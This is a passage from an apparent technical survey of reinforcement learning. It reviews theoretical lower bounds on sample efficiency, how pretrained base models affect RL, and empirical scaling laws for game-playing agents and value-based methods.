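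Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that good features alone do not do the same for RL. Their first bound concerns value functions. It applies to a family of problems with two actions, a total reward between 0 and 1, and features that predict the action values of every policy to within an error δ. To find a policy within 1/2 of the best with probability 0.9, any algorithm needs on the order of

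min( S, 2^H, e^(dδ²/16) )

episodes. The bound holds even if nothing in the problem is random and the learner knows where every action leads, so that only the reward is unknown.

The hard case is a tree of choices with one rewarding endpoint, much like the lock. Each state's features are a random vector of length 1, and in many dimensions such vectors are almost at right angles to one another. If the weights at each level equal the vector of the one state on the winning path, the weighted sum is close to 1 for that state and close to 0 for the rest. This gives an accurate formula for the values, but a learner that tries one path finds out almost nothing about the others. With an error of 0.1, the last term reaches 2²⁰ at about 22,000 features. Doubling the number of levers to 40 only doubles the number of features required, but raises the bound to about a trillion episodes.

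Even features that describe the best policy perfectly may not make trial and error efficient. On the lock, a single feature (+1 for up, −1 for down) and one weight per step can express the winning sequence. A learner that saw only the final reward would still face a million combinations, although it could read off the weights if it were shown the correct choices. Du and colleagues proved that finding a policy within 1/4 of the best with probability 0.9 can require on the order of min(2^H, 2^d) episodes, even when the best action's linear score exceeds the other actions' scores by a fixed margin. With a horizon of one step and the correct actions as labels, the task is ordinary linear classification, which needs only polynomially many examples. Imitating an expert over the full horizon also needs only polynomially many.

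Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) showed in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that even a perfect linear formula for the best policy's action values is not enough, a question the earlier results had left open. Even when the learner can query a simulator at any state and action, the worst case takes exponentially many queries in d or in H, whichever is smaller. Their construction needs a huge number of actions and makes the best action's advantage exponentially small at the last step, where random rewards hide it.

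*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) removes that second feature by requiring the best action to beat the second-best by a fixed amount in every state. The problem then becomes polynomial with a simulator but remains exponential in the smaller of d and H without one. In the paper's hard case, each step ends the useful part of the episode with a probability of at least one half, so at most one 20-step episode in 524,288 reaches the last step. Otherwise, the learner can find out about the best action only by picking it from exponentially many. A learner with a simulator avoids this difficulty because it can start at the last step.

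Other theorems show what makes learning from linear features polynomial again. Any one of these is enough:

- the best policy's action values are exactly linear, and neither the rewards nor the transitions are random
- those values are exactly linear, the best action has a clear advantage, and the learner has a simulator or the transitions vary little
- the features predict the transitions and the rewards, and not just the values, accurately enough
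- the best policy is linear, and an expert demonstrates it

Policy-gradient methods also have guarantees when episodes start from a range of states that covers those a good policy visits. Language models have some of these advantages because a developer can restart generation from any partial text, much as a simulator can start from any state. Pretraining also supplies demonstrations and a policy that already visits many good states.

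### Starting from a pretrained model

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) counts the answers a learner must generate separately from those it must submit for a reward, whereas most analyses combine the two counts. The paper considers policies that reweight the base model's probabilities using d fixed features. Training maximises the reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the base model.

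Their central quantity, the coverage coefficient C, is the largest ratio, over all prompts and answers, of the best policy's probability of giving an answer to the base model's probability of giving it. For the lock, C is at most 8.2 with the 90% base model and at most 1,048,576 with uniform guessing.

The lower bound covers problems with at most Y possible answers, a coverage coefficient of at most C, and differences of at most 1 between rewards. In the worst case, any algorithm in their framework must either request at least Y/8 rewards or generate a number of answers on the order of

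min( C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2) )

In the proof, the learner must find a single good answer. It can either sample from the base model until that answer appears or search the possible settings of the policy, which takes time exponential in d.

Good coverage is therefore necessary for reducing computation, but not for reducing the number of rewards. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that generates many answers from the base model and requests rewards only for those whose features differ enough from those of earlier answers. The number of rewards grows polynomially with d and does not depend on C, while the number of generated answers grows with C. This is useful when a reward requires a human judgement or a slow test. When a program can check answers with little computation, most of the computation goes to generating them, which the algorithm cannot avoid.

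They also prove that exploring token by token can replace coverage of whole answers with coverage of single tokens, if the best policy can be written as a model that generates one token at a time. On the lock, this would lower the coefficient from at most 8.2 to 1.1 for the base model, and from about a million to 2 for uniform guessing.

#### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study policy gradients more directly. Their model has fixed features and a trainable linear final layer. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, N tokens long, with k options for each token. They assume that some setting of the final layer's weights scores every correct next token above the alternatives by a margin γ when the earlier tokens are correct. The model receives a reward only if the whole response is correct.

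Their positive result concerns prompts on which the policy that generates the training data always has at least a probability α of giving the correct response. If a share s of all prompts meets this condition, then after T updates the trained model's expected probability of a correct response on them is at least

1 − O( 1 / (s · α · γ² · T) )

up to logarithmic factors, with a suitably adapted learning rate. A pass rate of 12% is therefore quite good enough to start from. A pass rate of k^(−N), which is what uniform guessing achieves, makes the required number of updates exponential in the length of the response.

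The likelihood quantile Q(ε) covers all prompts at once. If prompts are ranked by the base model's probability of success, Q(ε) is roughly that probability at the boundary of the worst fraction ε. For margins below 1/N, there are base models for which every learner, on some distribution of prompts, needs at least about 1/(Q(ε) · γ²) rewards to bring its error below ε. If the base model has almost no chance on 5% of prompts, reducing the error below 5% can take exponentially many rewards.

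Better pretraining does not remove this barrier in the worst case. Any pretraining method that uses fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples can leave Q(ε) as low as k^(−N), and ordinary supervised training already reaches an error of about ε once it has many more examples than that. Giving RL a reasonable start on the hardest prompts therefore takes about as many labelled examples as solving them with supervised learning.

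When each correct partial response earns a reward, the worst-case number of rewards depends on N · k instead of k^N, which for the lock means 40 instead of 1,048,576. This requires an accurate judge of partial responses, which Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume is available.

They tested the theory on synthetic sequences of 128 tokens. The base model's chance of success was below 10⁻¹² on 4 of 32 clusters of prompts. Policy gradients with a final reward never improved on any of these four, while rewards for partial responses raised the average. They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems. Post-training raised the likelihood quantile except on the hardest problems, where both models scored zero. But they estimated each probability from only 64 attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would fail all 64 about 94% of the time, so a score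 of zero does not show that the model had no chance.

#### When RL needs fewer samples than imitation

The barrier does not apply to a base model that has a moderate chance of success on every prompt. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) analyse such a case in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* and find that RL greatly outperforms further pretraining. The task is to find the parity of d bits, which is the product of d numbers that are each +1 or −1. A fraction p of the training examples work through the product one factor at a time, and the rest give only the answer. Neural networks learn the worked examples easily, but they are believed to need exponentially many samples to learn parity in a single step.

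Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, after pretraining, a linear model that generates one token at a time reproduces the mixture. It writes a correct worked solution with probability close to p and otherwise guesses. If p is below 1/3 and the model always picks the most probable next token, it gives a short answer and does no better than chance.

The RL stage is rejection fine-tuning, repeated in rounds. The worked solutions all survive the selection, but only half of the short guesses do, so each round doubles the odds of a worked solution:

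p → 2p / (1 + p)

If p starts at 1%, the share passes 1/3 after six rounds, and the model then solves every case. The theorem guarantees success in a number of training steps polynomial in d, provided p shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/d. It assumes a reward that checks the working as well as the answer.

Experiments with transformers, the networks used in language models, closely matched the theory. With 50 bits and p = 25%, accuracy was still near 50% after about ten million pretraining sequences, then rose to 100% after a few RL updates. RL failed if it began too early. In a similar test on multiplying seven-digit numbers, where 10% of the examples included worked solutions, the model never learned the worked method during pretraining, and RL could not succeed afterwards.

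RL has an advantage over imitating a poor mixture of examples, but not over supervised learning in general. When 75% of the parity examples included worked solutions, the model quickly learned the task from pretraining alone. RL contributed a way to select the useful examples without anyone labelling them.

### Worst cases and ordinary problems

A lower bound shows that a class contains at least one hard problem, but not how common such problems are. Du and colleagues point out that almost any choice of features makes their tree hard, so the difficulty does not depend on contrived features. But the tree itself has a single reward in an arbitrary place, with no clues along the way to its location. Deep Q-networks, an RL method that learns action values, needed millions of samples on some Atari games, whereas random search would need about 10³⁰¹ episodes if a game were a lock with 1,000 two-way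 choices.

Practising on related problems can also make a hard one easy. Suppose the learner starts with smaller locks, where the first opens with the correct first lever, the second with the correct first two, and so on. Each new lock adds one unknown choice and takes at most two attempts, so the learner opens all 20 locks within 40 episodes, even though its initial chance of opening the last one was about one in a million. A low initial pass rate is therefore only a barrier if training on easier problems doesn't raise it, and whether it does depends on how much the problems have in common.

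The assumptions about language models also differ from practice. Real mathematics problems usually have many acceptable solutions, so a model can have a good chance of success even if it is extremely unlikely to produce any particular one. The linear theories keep the features fixed, whereas full training changes them. Those changes could help a model generalise from problems it can solve to ones it can't, or damage what it already knows. The theorems count episodes, rewards or generated answers rather than FLOP, so a developer cannot use them to work out how large a model to train or how much computation each episode will take.

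## Scaling experiments with game-playing agents

The theorems bound the number of episodes, but a developer with a fixed budget must also choose between a larger model and more episodes. Researchers have studied that choice in games, where they can train hundreds of small agents and fit a curve to the results. The average score often doesn't rise smoothly with training, so fitting the curve can require a different measure of skill that does.

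### Why the average score misleads

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) uses StarPilot, a shooting game, to illustrate the problem. The agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 more for reaching the end of the level. It needs some ability to aim and dodge to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. The score therefore climbs unevenly even if the agent's skill grows steadily.

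Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with intrinsic performance, which is the least computation a model of any size in the same family needs to reach the same score. If averaging 20 points takes at least 15 units of computation, an agent that averages 20 has an intrinsic performance of 15, even if its own training took 40 units. This measure shows which model sizes waste computation, but not whether extra computation brings large or small improvements, because the intrinsic performance of the most efficient agents equals their computation by definition.

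Elo ratings, which come from chess, can show this. They give each player a number R such that

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player with a lead of 120 Elo points wins two-thirds of games, and one with a lead of 240 points wins about 80%. The scale is logarithmic, with playing strength defined as 10^(R/400), where R is the rating. If R rises by a fixed k points for each tenfold increase in computation, strength follows a power law in computation with exponent k/400.

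Elo ratings require opponents, which a single-player game lacks. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, published by Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind in October 2026, therefore uses simulated matches. Each agent plays the same 1,024 reserved levels, and for every pair of agents, the one with the higher score on a level wins that match. Only the order of the scores matters, so a sudden jump in points distorts the curve less.

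Because Elo ignores the margin of victory, an agent that beats a rival by 1 point on 80% of levels and loses by 50 on the rest would be rated 240 points higher, despite having a lower average score. Elo also relies on skill being transitive, so it would be useless for ranking three rock-paper-scissors players if one always chose rock, one always paper and one always scissors.

### AlphaZero on board games

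The first of these studies used AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning board games through self-play. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses the network to look ahead. Training then adjusts the network to match the moves the search selected and the game's final result. The search supplies a target for every move in every position, so the training signal is much denser than a pass/fail reward.

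Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models on Hex, a game in which two players place tokens and try to connect their own sides of the board. Hex can be played on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the difficulty of the problem, using boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, as well as the size of the model. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the agents during training, rated them by playing them against one another, and used a program that plays perfectly on these boards as the top of the rating scale.

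Once agents began to improve, the best rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training computation, until it reached perfect play. Each additional row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, so the largest board needed about 118,000 times as much as the smallest. Curves fitted to the small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the error shrank rapidly as Jones added more boards to the fit. Performance showed no sudden jumps as either computation or board size changed.

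Jones summarised the slope by saying that an agent with twice its opponent's computation wins two-thirds of games. A slope of 500 points per tenfold increase actually implies about 70%, and two-thirds would correspond to 400 points. Two-thirds is also how often the player with twice as much computation wins a toy game in which each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. Jones suggested that training in Hex might similarly build up a pool of strategies, but had no direct evidence for this.

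#### Training against playing

AlphaZero also uses computation when it plays, because it searches before every move. Jones varied the size of that search on the 9 × 9 board. An agent trained with ten times more computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation during play, until the search had shrunk to a single position. Using 100 times more computation during play improved play as much as using about 50 times more in training. For language models, Ord estimated that the same increase matched 10,000 times more computation in training.

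Jones had thought of computation during play as much less valuable than computation in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones suggested that this is possible because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training must improve play in all of them. However, the exchange rate compares factors rather than total amounts of computation. Training is done once but the search runs at every move, so heavier training is worth more to a developer who expects the agent to play many games.

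#### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros (2022) studied how large the network should be in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. They trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five tokens and must rotate a quarter of the board after each move. A player has up to 288 possible moves per turn in Pentago, compared with at most 7 in Connect Four. For each setting, they trained six agents with different random seeds.

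Playing strength scaled with nearly identical exponents in the two games. When training length did not limit the agents, their strength grew as N^0.88 in Connect Four and N^0.87 in Pentago, where N is the number of parameters. With the best model size for each computation budget C, strength grew as C^0.55 in both games, or about 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in computation. Together, these relationships imply that the best N should grow as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62, which matched the sizes of the best agents.

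These figures count only the computation for self-play. The search required about 2,000 forward passes through the network for every backward pass, so almost all the computation went into producing data. Larger networks reached higher ratings than smaller ones from the same number of positions.

According to the fitted law, developers should stop training long before an agent stops improving and use the remaining budget for a larger network. If the law extended to Go and chess, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero networks would have been up to 100 times too small for their training budgets. Neumann and Gros had good reason to be cautious about extending it, because Go and chess are much larger than the games used to fit the law, DeepMind used a different kind of network, and a small network can search more positions in the time allowed for a move.

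We also don't know why the slope was much steeper for Hex than for Connect Four and Pentago. The cause may be the game itself, or that Jones made networks deeper as well as wider while Neumann and Gros changed only the width.

### How large a model should be without search

Hilton and colleagues studied policy-gradient methods with no search, which are closer to the RL now used for language models. They trained agents on StarPilot and two other simple video games, on a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and on an artificial task with handwritten digits. With N parameters and E steps of experience, they found that intrinsic performance I fitted

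I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^a + (E_c/E)^b

where a, b, β, N_c and E_c are positive constants for each game. The first term is the penalty for a finite model and the second the penalty for finite experience. Kaplan and colleagues had used essentially the same formula for language models, with the loss in place of I^(−β).

Total computation is roughly proportional to N times E, so a larger model leaves fewer steps to train it on. The best compromise makes

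N ∝ C^(b/(a + b))

On the hard version of StarPilot, a was 0.45 and b was 0.53, so the best model size grew as C^0.54. The exponent on C ranged from about 0.40 to 0.65 across the video games. It was 0.76 for Dota 2 and between 0.66 and 0.80 for the digits. The range across all these tasks, about 0.40 to 0.80, includes both the 0.50 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for language and the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues found.

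The exponents are uncertain. Hilton and colleagues took snapshots at different points of the same run instead of tuning a separate learning-rate schedule for each budget, a shortcut that had also distorted the early language results. They thought careful measurement might give about 0.5 everywhere, but they could not tell from their data.

The best model size at a given budget differed far more than the exponents did. They concluded that it was consistently smaller for games than for language or image models, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. The table applies their fitted formulas to a budget of 8.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. For language, this extends the law of Hoffmann and colleagues to a smaller budget than they tested.

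| Task | Best size in parameters | FLOP per step or token | Steps or tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 27 million | 160 million | 540 million |
| StarPilot, easy | 690,000 | 1.5 billion | 58 million |
| StarPilot, hard | 400,000 | 850 million | 100 million |
| Dota 2 | 140,000 | 1.1 million | 77 billion |

Parameter counts understate how much computation the StarPilot models use. Their image-processing network applies each parameter at many positions in the picture, and training makes 9 forward and 7 backward passes over each step. A model with 400,000 parameters therefore uses more computation per step than the language model uses per token. Hilton and colleagues warned that this could distort their comparison and suggested measuring model size in FLOP per forward pass instead.

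Dota 2 is a much better comparison, because its network uses about as many FLOP per parameter as a language model. The best Dota 2 model was about 190 times smaller than the best language model and needed about 140 times as many steps as the language model needed tokens. This is the study's strongest evidence that RL needs much more data for a given amount of computation, although it comes from one game with one random seed per model.

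We can also see the returns to computation without Elo when the outcome is simply success or failure. In CoinRun, one of the video games, the agent either collects a coin at the end of the level or doesn't. The ratio of failures to successes fell as C^(−0.40) or C^(−0.48), depending on the difficulty setting, so ten times more computation cut the ratio to between a third and two-fifths of its previous value.

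#### What a longer horizon costs

Hilton and colleagues suspected that games need more data than language because rewards in games arrive longer after the actions that earned them. They tested this with the handwritten digits. The agent labels one digit per step and immediately gets a reward of 1 or 0. The digits are unrelated to one another, so an ideal learner would credit each reward only to the latest label. Hilton and colleagues made the learner spread credit over earlier labels as well, and they varied the horizon h, which controls how far back the credit extends, from 1 to 256 steps.

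The additional rewards have nothing to do with the label that receives the credit, so they only add noise. The variance of the gradient is approximately

Σ + Π · (h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ is the noise in the task itself and Π measures the noise from misplaced credit. At h = 1 the second part vanishes, and for long horizons it grows in proportion to h. Averaging over more samples can cancel the extra noise, so the number of steps needed should rise along a straight line as h grows. The steps needed for 99% accuracy followed that line closely, though less so for short horizons and large models.

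Once the horizon is long enough for misplaced credit to dominate, doubling it should therefore double the computation that suits a given model size, without changing the exponent. This linear growth is much slower than the exponential growth in the lock example because any guess in the digit task gets a useful reward, so the agent doesn't need to explore. The linear growth covers only the computation needed for credit assignment, and a long task with a single reward at the end may need far more.

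### Predicting runs 100 times larger

These studies explained completed runs and, apart from Jones's work on board sizes, did little to test predictions. Zheng and colleagues aimed mainly to test predictions. They fitted their laws to small runs, then checked them at 10 and 100 times the largest budget used for the fit.

They used A2C, a simple policy-gradient method in which one network learns both a policy and a value function. A2C makes an action more probable if the outcome is better than the value function predicted. They tested it on StarPilot and on Craftax, an open-ended, multi-level game that rewards the agent for achievements such as defeating enemies.

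The first step was a search for the best learning rate and batch size (the amount of experience used in each update) at compute budgets from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOP. The search covered seven values of each, with four model sizes at most budgets. The best batch size grew with the compute budget C, as C^0.39 in StarPilot and C^0.26 in Craftax, while the best learning rate changed little.

Next they used these rules to train models of several sizes at each budget, with ten random seeds per size, and found the best size by fitting a parabola. The best model size, measured in FLOP per frame, grew as C^0.44 in StarPilot and C^0.43 in Craftax. With ten times more computation, the best model is therefore about 2.7 times larger and trains on about 3.7 times more frames. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, ten times the largest budget in the fit, the law overestimated the best size by 31% in StarPilot and 3% in Craftax. Using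 the predicted size instead of the best one lowered the Elo rating by only about 8 points in StarPilot and 25 in Craftax.

The best Elo rating rose by about 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in computation. Average scores were far less predictable. In StarPilot, a straight line fitted the scores of the small runs well but predicted those of the larger runs poorly. In Craftax, a straight line did not fit even the small runs.

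The table converts the slopes of all these studies into the chance of beating an agent trained with a tenth of the computation.

| Game | Method | Elo points per tenfold computation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | AlphaZero | 500 | 95% |
| Connect Four | AlphaZero | 220 | 78% |
| Pentago | AlphaZero | 220 | 78% |
| StarPilot | A2C | 241 | 80% |
| Craftax | A2C | 224 | 78% |

Four of the five are surprisingly similar, but this may be a coincidence. A win in StarPilot means a higher score on the same level, which is very different from beating an opponent. The table also cannot show whether A2C learns as efficiently as AlphaZero, because each game's ratings are on a different scale.

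For the final test, Zheng and colleagues trained one model size per game with 10¹⁹ FLOP. In Craftax, the agents scored 54.0%, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published result they cite. But the new agents used 135 billion frames, about 34 times the earlier agent's 4 billion, so the higher score does not show that the new method learns more from each frame.

In both games, the law predicted ratings about 80 points higher than the agents achieved. An agent with the predicted rating would beat the real one in about 61% of matches. That error is fairly small for a run 100 times larger than those used in the fit, but improvement may have been slowing. With the predicted model size at both budgets, the Craftax rating rose by only 123 points between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, instead of the expected 224. The StarPilot rating rose by 210 points instead of 241. The top budget had only one model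 size, so we cannot tell whether returns were starting to shrink or the chosen settings were no longer the best.

A scaling law can therefore predict fairly well how performance improves with computation, even when agents need enormous amounts of data to learn. Hilton and colleagues tried to exclude the effect of small networks by extrapolating their fit to an infinitely wide one. They estimated that it would still need about 18 million steps to average 20 points in StarPilot, roughly 10,000 times as many as a person. Their crude estimate for Dota 2 was 100 to 1,000 times as many. Pretraining should narrow the gap, because these agents learned from scratch, while people already know how to recognise objects when they start. The extra steps are easy to generate in a simulated game, but not with a robot or in a task that needs human judgement.

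### When larger models do worse

Results on Craftax followed their overall trend only from about 10¹⁵ FLOP. Zheng and colleagues compared two model sizes and found that the larger model did better at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵. In pretraining scaling laws, by contrast, the best model size only increases with the compute budget.

They attribute the reversal to a detail of the game. On most levels the agent must defeat eight enemies before the door to the next level opens. On the first level the door to the dungeon is always open, but it stands in the middle of a mountain and is hard to reach. Agents therefore learn to fight first. When they later learn to reach the dungeon, they stop fighting, even though fighting still earns rewards. The new skill replaces the old one, so the agent can reuse the same capacity and a larger network has little advantage. The smaller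 network also trains on more frames with the same computation.

The agents' achievements fit this account. Up to 10¹⁴ FLOP, they rarely entered the dungeon and improved mainly at fighting. At 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, they entered it and avoided battles. Zheng and colleagues compare this to ray interference, in which one source of reward suppresses learning from another. An agent that runs past its enemies gets little practice fighting them, whereas a supervised dataset would keep its examples of fighting. This explanation is still a conjecture because the researchers did not repeat the experiment with the first door locked or with another algorithm.

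In their 2022 study, Neumann and Gros also found a more lasting reversal in agents trained on Oware, a board game in which players capture seeds from pits. Ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point, but the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones. A larger network can represent any strategy that a smaller one can, so the problem had to be in the training. Neumann and Gros suspected that the cause was the input format, which gave the number of seeds in each pit as a whole number.

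Two years later, Neumann and Gros (2024) proposed a different explanation in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, where they also found the same reversal in Checkers. Agents with different settings reached higher ratings in Oware, so the networks had not reached perfect play.

The new explanation is based on how often each position occurs. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of a position falls roughly as a power of its rank, much as word frequencies do in language, and agents predict the outcome best in the most common positions. One theory of language models derives their scaling laws from this pattern by assuming that a larger model learns common things first and then rarer ones. The most common positions in both games are openings, which matter a great deal.

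In Oware and Checkers, players remove pieces as the game goes on, and many games end in the same few nearly empty positions. A search can solve these endings without much help from the network. In Oware, larger networks evaluated endings more accurately than smaller ones did, but were less accurate on openings. The largest network's error on openings fell at first and then rose late in training, while its error on endings kept falling.

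Neumann and Gros suggest that the training targets for openings keep shifting as the agent's play changes, while an ending has almost the same result whoever plays it. The network would then forget openings but not endings. Their evidence is mostly a correlation, and it is weaker for Checkers. Removing late positions from training did not fix the problem in Oware.

Whatever caused the reversal in Oware, a developer who had fitted a scaling law to the small and medium networks would have wrongly predicted that the largest networks would play best. Results from Connect Four and Pentago would not have helped, even though the agents for those games use the same algorithm and have almost the same scaling exponents. For RL, a developer has to fit the law on the task in question and test it at a larger scale before relying on it for an expensive run.

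## Scaling experiments with learned value functions

The policy-gradient agents in StarPilot and Craftax learned from episodes their current policy had just produced, then discarded them. This on-policy learning is wasteful when experience is hard to collect. Off-policy methods can also learn from old episodes, or from episodes produced by another policy or a person. Most off-policy methods rely on a value function, and for years researchers found that larger networks and more training on the same data often made them perform worse.

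### Learning from later estimates

A value function Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. An agent could learn it by waiting for the end of each episode and using the actual total. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead uses the agent's own estimate for the next state. Suppose action a earns a reward r and leads to state s′, where the policy would choose action a′. The update is

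Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The target is r + γ · Q(s′, a′), and the expression in brackets is the TD error. In deep RL, a neural network computes Q, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared TD error. A slightly outdated copy of the network usually computes the Q-value in the target, so that the target changes more slowly.

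In a two-step episode, the agent acts in state A, reaches state B, acts again and earns a reward of 1. Both estimates start at 0, with η = 0.5 and γ = 1. Each pass over the episode updates A before B.

| Pass | Target for A | New estimate for A | New estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

All three passes use the same episode, and further passes bring both estimates close to the correct value of 1. Because repeated updates learn more from old data, value learning is attractive when experience is scarce. The data can come from another policy, because a′ is the action the current policy would choose, whatever the agent did at the time.

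Errors spread in the same way. If the network overrates B at 1.2, every update moves A towards 1.2. If each step of a 500-step episode adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the estimate for the first step is off by 5. The errors also tend to be overestimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 1 and the network rates them at 0.9 and 1.1. A policy that prefers the higher rating picks the second action, so the target for the previous step is too high. In supervised learning, errors don't spread this way because the labels don't depend on the network's predictions.

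### Why larger networks once did harm

Networks for control tasks stayed small long after language models had grown to billions of parameters. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* puts the usual depth at two to five layers. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) recounts that simply enlarging the network often made training diverge. Training more on the same data could also lower performance.

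Moving targets are one proposed cause, since each update changes the values the network must fit next. Another is overfitting to early experience. The stored data come largely from older and weaker policies, so a network can fit them well and still misjudge the situations the improved policy reaches. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* measured this overfitting by comparing the TD error on randomly chosen stored steps with the error on the 16 newest ones. The gap grew with the number of updates per step of experience and shrank with smaller batches.

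After many updates, a network can also lose plasticity, the ability to fit new targets. Earlier researchers had linked this loss to growing parameter values. In the same experiments, parameters grew faster with more updates and with higher learning rates, so lowering the learning rate was a partial remedy.

By 2024 researchers had methods that could use larger networks. BRO (Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic), by Nauman and colleagues, uses a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Layer normalization keeps the numbers passing between layers in a standard range. BRO also resets all the network's parameters every 2.5 million updates to restore plasticity. Performance drops sharply after a reset but usually recovers quickly and often ends up higher than before.

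Fu and colleagues fitted a formula to BRO's original results on six difficult tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids. According to that fit, with two updates per step, a network of 600,000 parameters needs about 1.45 million steps to reach the target score, and one of 6 million parameters needs about 860,000. BRO's runs all used the same batch size. On some tasks, though, a larger network or more updates made the results worse.

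Farebrother and colleagues (2024) changed the loss function instead. They divided the range of possible values into bins and trained the network to predict which bin the target fell in, as an image classifier predicts a category. This may be more stable because the gradient of a squared error grows with the error, while the gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to each of the network's output scores stays between −1 and 1. But the target still depends on the network's own estimates, so errors can accumulate over many steps.

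### What reusing data costs

Once these repairs had made training stable enough, researchers could measure the trade-off between data and computation. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* covers 12 simulated control tasks and three algorithms. Its central quantity is σ, the number of updates per step of experience. The number of steps D needed to reach a given score followed

D = D_min · (1 + (β/σ)^α)

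where D_min is a minimum that no amount of reuse can lower. Computation follows from

C ≈ 10 · N · B · σ · D

with N parameters and a batch of B steps per update. The factor is 10, compared with 6 in pretraining, because each update needs two additional forward passes. The best batch size and the best learning rate both fell as σ rose.

For four tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard set of simulated environments, β was 4.02, α was 0.69, and the best batch size was proportional to σ^(−0.33). These values give the following resource use relative to one update per step.

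| Updates per step | Experience needed | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 73% | 115% |
| 4 | 55% | 140% |
| 8 | 45% | 181% |
| 16 | 38% | 246% |

Reusing experience therefore improves sample efficiency but reduces compute efficiency. The tradeoff was worse for BRO on the DeepMind Control tasks, where going from one update per step to eight reduced the experience needed by only 28% and more than doubled the computation. At one update per step, those agents already needed only about 1.55 times the minimum experience, compared with 3.6 times for the Gym agents.

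Whether reusing data is worthwhile depends on how hard new data is to collect. The researchers represented this with a total budget C + δD, where δ is the amount of computation treated as equivalent to one step. δ is high for a robot that takes a second to move, so its developer should reuse data heavily, and low for a simulator that produces billions of steps. On the fastest simulator in the study, they tested ratios from one update per 1,024 steps to one per 65,536.

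### Balancing size, batch and reuse

That study kept the network size fixed for each set of tasks. Fu and colleagues varied network size together with the batch size and σ, using networks with between 256 and 4,096 units per layer. They also collected a separate set of experience that the network never trained on, to check how well its estimates generalised.

With small networks, larger batches lowered the TD error on training data but often raised it on held-out data. With large networks, both errors fell until batches became very big. Fu and colleagues call the small networks' problem TD-overfitting. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which larger networks would be more at risk. A small network has to use the same internal features for many different situations, so improving one estimate disturbs others, and the disturbed estimates then become targets. A larger batch makes each update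 follow those poor targets more precisely.

To test this explanation, they trained a second network purely by supervised learning to copy the main network's targets, without letting it influence the main network's training. When the main network was small, the copy had a high error on held-out data, even if the copy was large. When the main network had 2,048 units per layer, copies with only 512 could match its targets quite well. The problem was therefore mostly the quality of the targets, and enlarging only the network that fitted them did little to solve it.

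Their laws for batch size and experience can be applied to a task where a simulated humanoid must crawl. Computation is measured relative to the first row and, following Fu and colleagues, leaves out the batch size.

| Parameters | Updates per step | Best batch size | Steps needed | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 135 | 810,000 | 1 |
| 1 million | 8 | 72 | 720,000 | 7 |
| 10 million | 1 | 900 | 460,000 | 6 |
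| 10 million | 8 | 480 | 370,000 | 37 |

On this count, the larger network reduces the experience needed far more than heavy reuse does, and it uses slightly less compute. Fu and colleagues left out the batch size because a GPU can process a batch in parallel, so a bigger batch hardly lengthens the run. If we count every FLOP, the third row uses about 38 times as many as the first, and the second row less than 4 times as many. But the larger network could use a smaller batch. In their tests, training with a batch between an eighth and a quarter of the best size took only about 38% more experience.

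Over four tasks, using additional computation only for reuse required 26% more experience than dividing it between reuse and network size according to the paper's laws, and using it only for a larger network required 11% more. The paper recommends enlarging the network and raising σ a little. For combinations outside the range of the fit, the predicted amount of experience was off by 18% on average. The best combination was hard to predict, even with more than 50 random seeds per setting on the crawling task, because many combinations performed almost equally well.

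### Shortening the horizon

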